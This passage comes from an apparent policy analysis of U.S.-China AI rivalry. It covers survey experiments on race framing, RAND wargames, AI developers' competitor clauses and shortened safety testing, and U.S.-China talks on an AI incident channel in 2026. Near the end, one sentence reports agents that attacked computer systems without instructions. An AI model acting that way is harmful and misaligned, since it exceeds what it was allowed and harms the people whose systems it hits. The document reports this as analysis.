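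Americans clearly preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The overall preference for international rules therefore came from the other five countries. This weakens the case that public pressure will bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement, since the American and Chinese publics matter most and showed no clear preference for international rules. Chinese respondents may also have been cautious about what they told a survey company, and their government doesn't have to face them in an election.

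Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the preference for safety was 8.5 percentage points weaker among people with high incomes, a high level of education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages. Most officials and executives belong to the first group, which may be one reason why policy in Washington puts more weight on innovation than American voters do.

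None of the proposals mentioned a rival. Someone who prefers safety to innovation might choose differently if that meant China would win, so the study doesn't directly test the race argument.

### Does the argument persuade people?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about an arms race on 2,000 Americans as part of the 2018 survey. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

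- A National Security Council official urged the country to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appeared in an article with the same warning and called for AI that would serve all people.

All participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

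On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The official's call to stay ahead made no clear difference to either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to the Center for the Governance of AI, but the article with Hawking had little effect even though it contained the same warning. Musk may have been more persuasive, or the result may have been partly chance, since testing three articles on two statements gave six opportunities to find an effect.

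Most people surveyed in 2018 didn't see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between support for the two, and −0.12 among people who had read Musk's warning. The correlation would have been close to −1 if everyone who supported one had opposed the other. Change Research found a similar view in 2025, when voters wanted both a lead and stricter rules.

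Even the experiment's comparison group read that a race was beginning, which is an important limitation for a test of race framing. Zhang and Dafoe could therefore measure the effect of different arguments about what to do in a race, but not the effect of being told there is one. Participants also answered immediately after reading a single short article, whereas officials in Washington have heard the argument for years.

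The same survey asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on various problems. The average answer was 48% for making AI act in line with human values and 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties. Zhang and Dafoe didn't test whether talk of a race lowers these estimates, which would be useful to know because restraint in an assurance game depends on them.

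No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned ordinary Americans, officials or Chinese citizens to hear or not hear that the United States and China are in an AI race. Such an experiment would be simple to run with the public. Half the participants would read about a proposed safety rule, and the other half would read the same text with an added sentence about China overtaking the United States. Any difference in support for the rule would measure the sentence's effect. Officials would be harder to recruit, but their answers would matter more because campaigns that use the race argument often target a few legislators or a governor.

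### Playing out the race

Researchers can watch officials and experts play out a crisis that they couldn't create for a real president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, in which players advise an American president and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that its system has passed a threshold for AGI and asks the government for help.

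Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI itself wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players' opinions about AGI mattered as much as their views on China. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, including some that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Many also wanted the government to be able to check for itself whether a company or a country had really built AGI.

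News of a Chinese programme therefore didn't settle what the United States should do, even among people who had received the same briefing. But RAND's designers told the players that China was racing, so the exercise can't show how officials would interpret the vague and conflicting evidence they have about China's real plans.

By October 2025, RAND staff had held 52 sessions of such games using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, according to Rich Girven. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Repeating a game shows whether different groups react similarly to the same scenario, but every group still works with the designers' assumptions. Players also have only two hours and face no real consequences if they choose badly.

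All the players in Two Moonshots are on the American side, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game from 2018, play both governments and leading AI companies competing to build transformative AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games and reported that racing tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. However, the designers created the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they wrote the rules that determine how dangerous a race is.

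## Safety practice and U.S.-China talks under rivalry

Critics of the race framing expect developers who fear falling behind to cut corners on safety, and governments that see AI as a contest to refuse to cooperate. In practice, competition has weakened some safety commitments, but most of the documented pressure came from other American companies. The U.S. and Chinese governments have kept talking, though by December 2026 they had agreed on little that either could verify.

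### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards those abilities require. Several include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a less careful rival develops those abilities first.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, included a narrow clause for an emergency in which a bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company adopted a much broader clause. If any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the U.S. government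 to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that before relaxing its safeguards, it would confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable ones, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

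The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company. Suppose safeguards cut the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon from 5% to 1%. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that model instead, and the safeguards reduce the risk by much less. But every company can reason this way, so the least careful developer lowers the standard for the others. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of its rival on safety limits how far its own standard could fall but doesn't prevent it from falling.

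OpenAI's clause applies equally to American and Chinese rivals. A Chinese company could trigger it without trying to win a race, by releasing a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. American companies also release open models, but the most capable ones are now Chinese.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

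This is the clearest case of a developer citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic wasn't using the competitor clause, because it didn't say that a particular rival had crossed a particular threshold. OpenAI hadn't announced using its own clause by then either. Weakening the commitment didn't always make Anthropic less cautious, since two months later it kept Mythos Preview from general release.

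Anthropic's condition for a delay relies on the same argument as the case for an American lead, that whoever is ahead has room to be careful, but applies it to a single company. It also has the same weakness, because when several companies are close together, each can truthfully say that it isn't far enough ahead to stop.

### Which rivals apply the pressure

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is one of the better-documented cases of haste. Employees told *The Washington Post* that the company squeezed safety testing into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives wanted to release the model before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

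In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for safety checks that had once taken months. Its sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, which may well be true, so shorter tests aren't necessarily worse. Three months later xAI, which had started late and was trying to catch up, released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. Formal models predict this kind of behaviour from a competitor that is somewhat behind, but here the competitor was a California company rather than a Chinese one.

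The best test of Chinese pressure is what happened after DeepSeek released R1. Within about a week, Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, but Altman had announced in December that it was planned for around the end of January, and the company published safety results with it. There is no sign that R1 shortened OpenAI's tests.

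American companies have reason to worry more about each other than about Chinese ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors who know one another's abilities take fewer precautions as the gap between them narrows. The leading American developers are closer to one another than to any Chinese company. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other.

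These cases are a biased sample because they come from unhappy employees and launches that attracted reporters. A company that delayed a model for more testing might leave no public trace. Researchers with access to internal records of how long companies tested each model could check whether testing became shorter after a rival's release, and whether it mattered if the rival was American or Chinese.

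China may affect American safety practice more as an argument against regulation than as a direct competitor. A safety rule that bound every American developer would remove much of the competitive pressure among them, since none would lose ground to the others by following it. The usual objection to such a rule is that it would help China. Fear of China can therefore keep American companies racing each other even when no Chinese model is good enough to take their customers.

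### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. One of the American officials was Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the chip controls. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

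They did cooperate in other ways that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop the technology. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment in almost the same words. They gave up little by making it, since neither had said it wanted to give the decision to a machine, and neither could check whether the other complied. About two weeks later, Biden's administration tightened the chip controls again.

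Trump's administration was more hostile to international agreements on AI. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a declaration that China signed at a summit in Paris. A year later neither country joined the 35 governments that endorsed a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. In spring 2026 Washington and Beijing considered official talks on AI, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The White House postponed its order on AI safety that same month.

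### The September summit

The talks began that September as part of trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Central Television reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Diplomats and national security officials had conducted the earlier talks in Geneva. Putting economic officials in charge connected AI to negotiations that both presidents cared about, but also meant that a tariff dispute could delay work on safety.

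Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statements published side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical but differ on the dialogue's name and the date of its next session.

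| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept calling it AI. The difference in terms matters little while officials are only exchanging views, but it could matter if they had to decide which systems an agreement covered.

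Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. An AI incident could be harder to recognize than a missile launch, because it might begin as unusual traffic on a company's network. Officials would have to decide how serious it was before they knew what had caused it. A government might also hesitate to report that it had lost control of a system, because the report would reveal a weakness to its main rival.

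A channel is also useless if one side won't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the November session in an article carried by Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two countries define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when one side fails to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that officials had run out of time in September and planned to take up specific issues in November. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the account he thought his state could start building trust with China while the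 federal government moved more slowly.

At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

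Within about a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. At the same time, he announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns, signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei had proposed two steps in September, an agreement among companies and an approach to China, and Trump thus accepted only the first.

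An agreement among American companies could still help, because the companies that have most visibly rushed each other are American. But a voluntary agreement is weakest when a company most wants to break it, such as just before a rival's launch. Anthropic's policy change in February shows how a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it thinks its competitors won't match it.

### The Shenzhen meeting

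On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). As of 17 November, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

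Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The three accounts of what they agreed about AI don't match.

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters carried his remarks, which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
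- The Chinese state news agency's account, published by Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, has Xi calling for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It records no agreement on guardrails or on military decisions.

The agreement Bessent described would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas this one depends on an American official's description. Bessent also described it in two ways, saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without them. An army could meet the second standard by having a general approve an operation and letting a machine choose every target after that.

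Even the stricter version might not change much, because a rule that a person must be involved does little good unless that person has the time and information to say no. At the pace Maven allowed in Iran, more than 1,000 targets in a day, one officer reviewing them all without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each.

Trump also used his visit to reject international rules for AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This is consistent with what he told NBC, since two countries can agree on a few limits without a global regulator, but it makes it harder to guess which limits he had in mind.

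It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the date and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry told him to ask the department responsible, according to Beijing Daily. American officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the session, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Caixin apparently did not, since a photo caption it published on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The caption accompanied an article by Abiri, who proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

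### Why they talked and why they agreed on so little

Bessent sees no conflict between competing and cooperating. In the same interview he said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition wouldn't affect the agreement on military AI. The dates partly support him, since the race framing evidently doesn't make cooperation impossible. Both Biden's and Trump's officials held talks while restricting chips. Xi came to Washington less than two weeks after Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip restrictions.

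Rivalry could still explain why the AI agreements are so thin. The best evidence is Trump's statement that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to stay ahead. At the September summit, the two governments agreed only to a dialogue and an undefined channel on AI. Other results of the summit were more specific. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and it added export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl.

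But officials have bargained over trade and drugs for years, and quantities of coal are easier to define than AI incidents. ABC News described the Chinese statement on the military memorandum as light on details too, although that memorandum concerned crises in general. Kratsios objected to global governance, which this administration might oppose even if China had no AI industry.

Another explanation, from supporters of an American lead, is that China joined the talks because it was behind. Salib's argument about using the threat of throttling to get a deal depends on a similar assumption. The record so far gives it little support. China agreed to talks in 2024 and had been proposing international cooperation on AI since 2023, so it needed little persuading to attend. It also joined the September dialogue only two months after Kimi K3 had brought it close to the American frontier. China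 also had strengths of its own. After the White House raised tariffs in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and Washington was still trying to restore normal shipments at the September summit.

Fear of an accident may have mattered more than either side's strength. The summit followed weeks of public warnings about AI, some of them prompted by the agents that attacked computer systems without instructions. Two governments might create a channel for reporting incidents after an event like that. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. In an assurance game, such a habit could give each government better reasons to expect restraint from the other, but only if officials' statements prove true.

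Future talks could help separate these explanations. The American lead over K3 had grown by November, so if American strength moves Beijing, Chinese negotiators should soon offer more than they did in September. For example, they might accept outside testing of their models without asking for chips in return. Records of the talks would be better evidence, especially if they showed which proposals each side rejected and why.

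By mid-November, the two governments had not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the number of a staffed phone line. If the wish to stay ahead keeps the agreements thin, officials should resist limits on development but readily settle details like these, which would not weaken either country's position or slow any American company. Their absence suggests haste or mistrust at least as much as fear of losing the race, and the Chinese negotiators did say they had run out of time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
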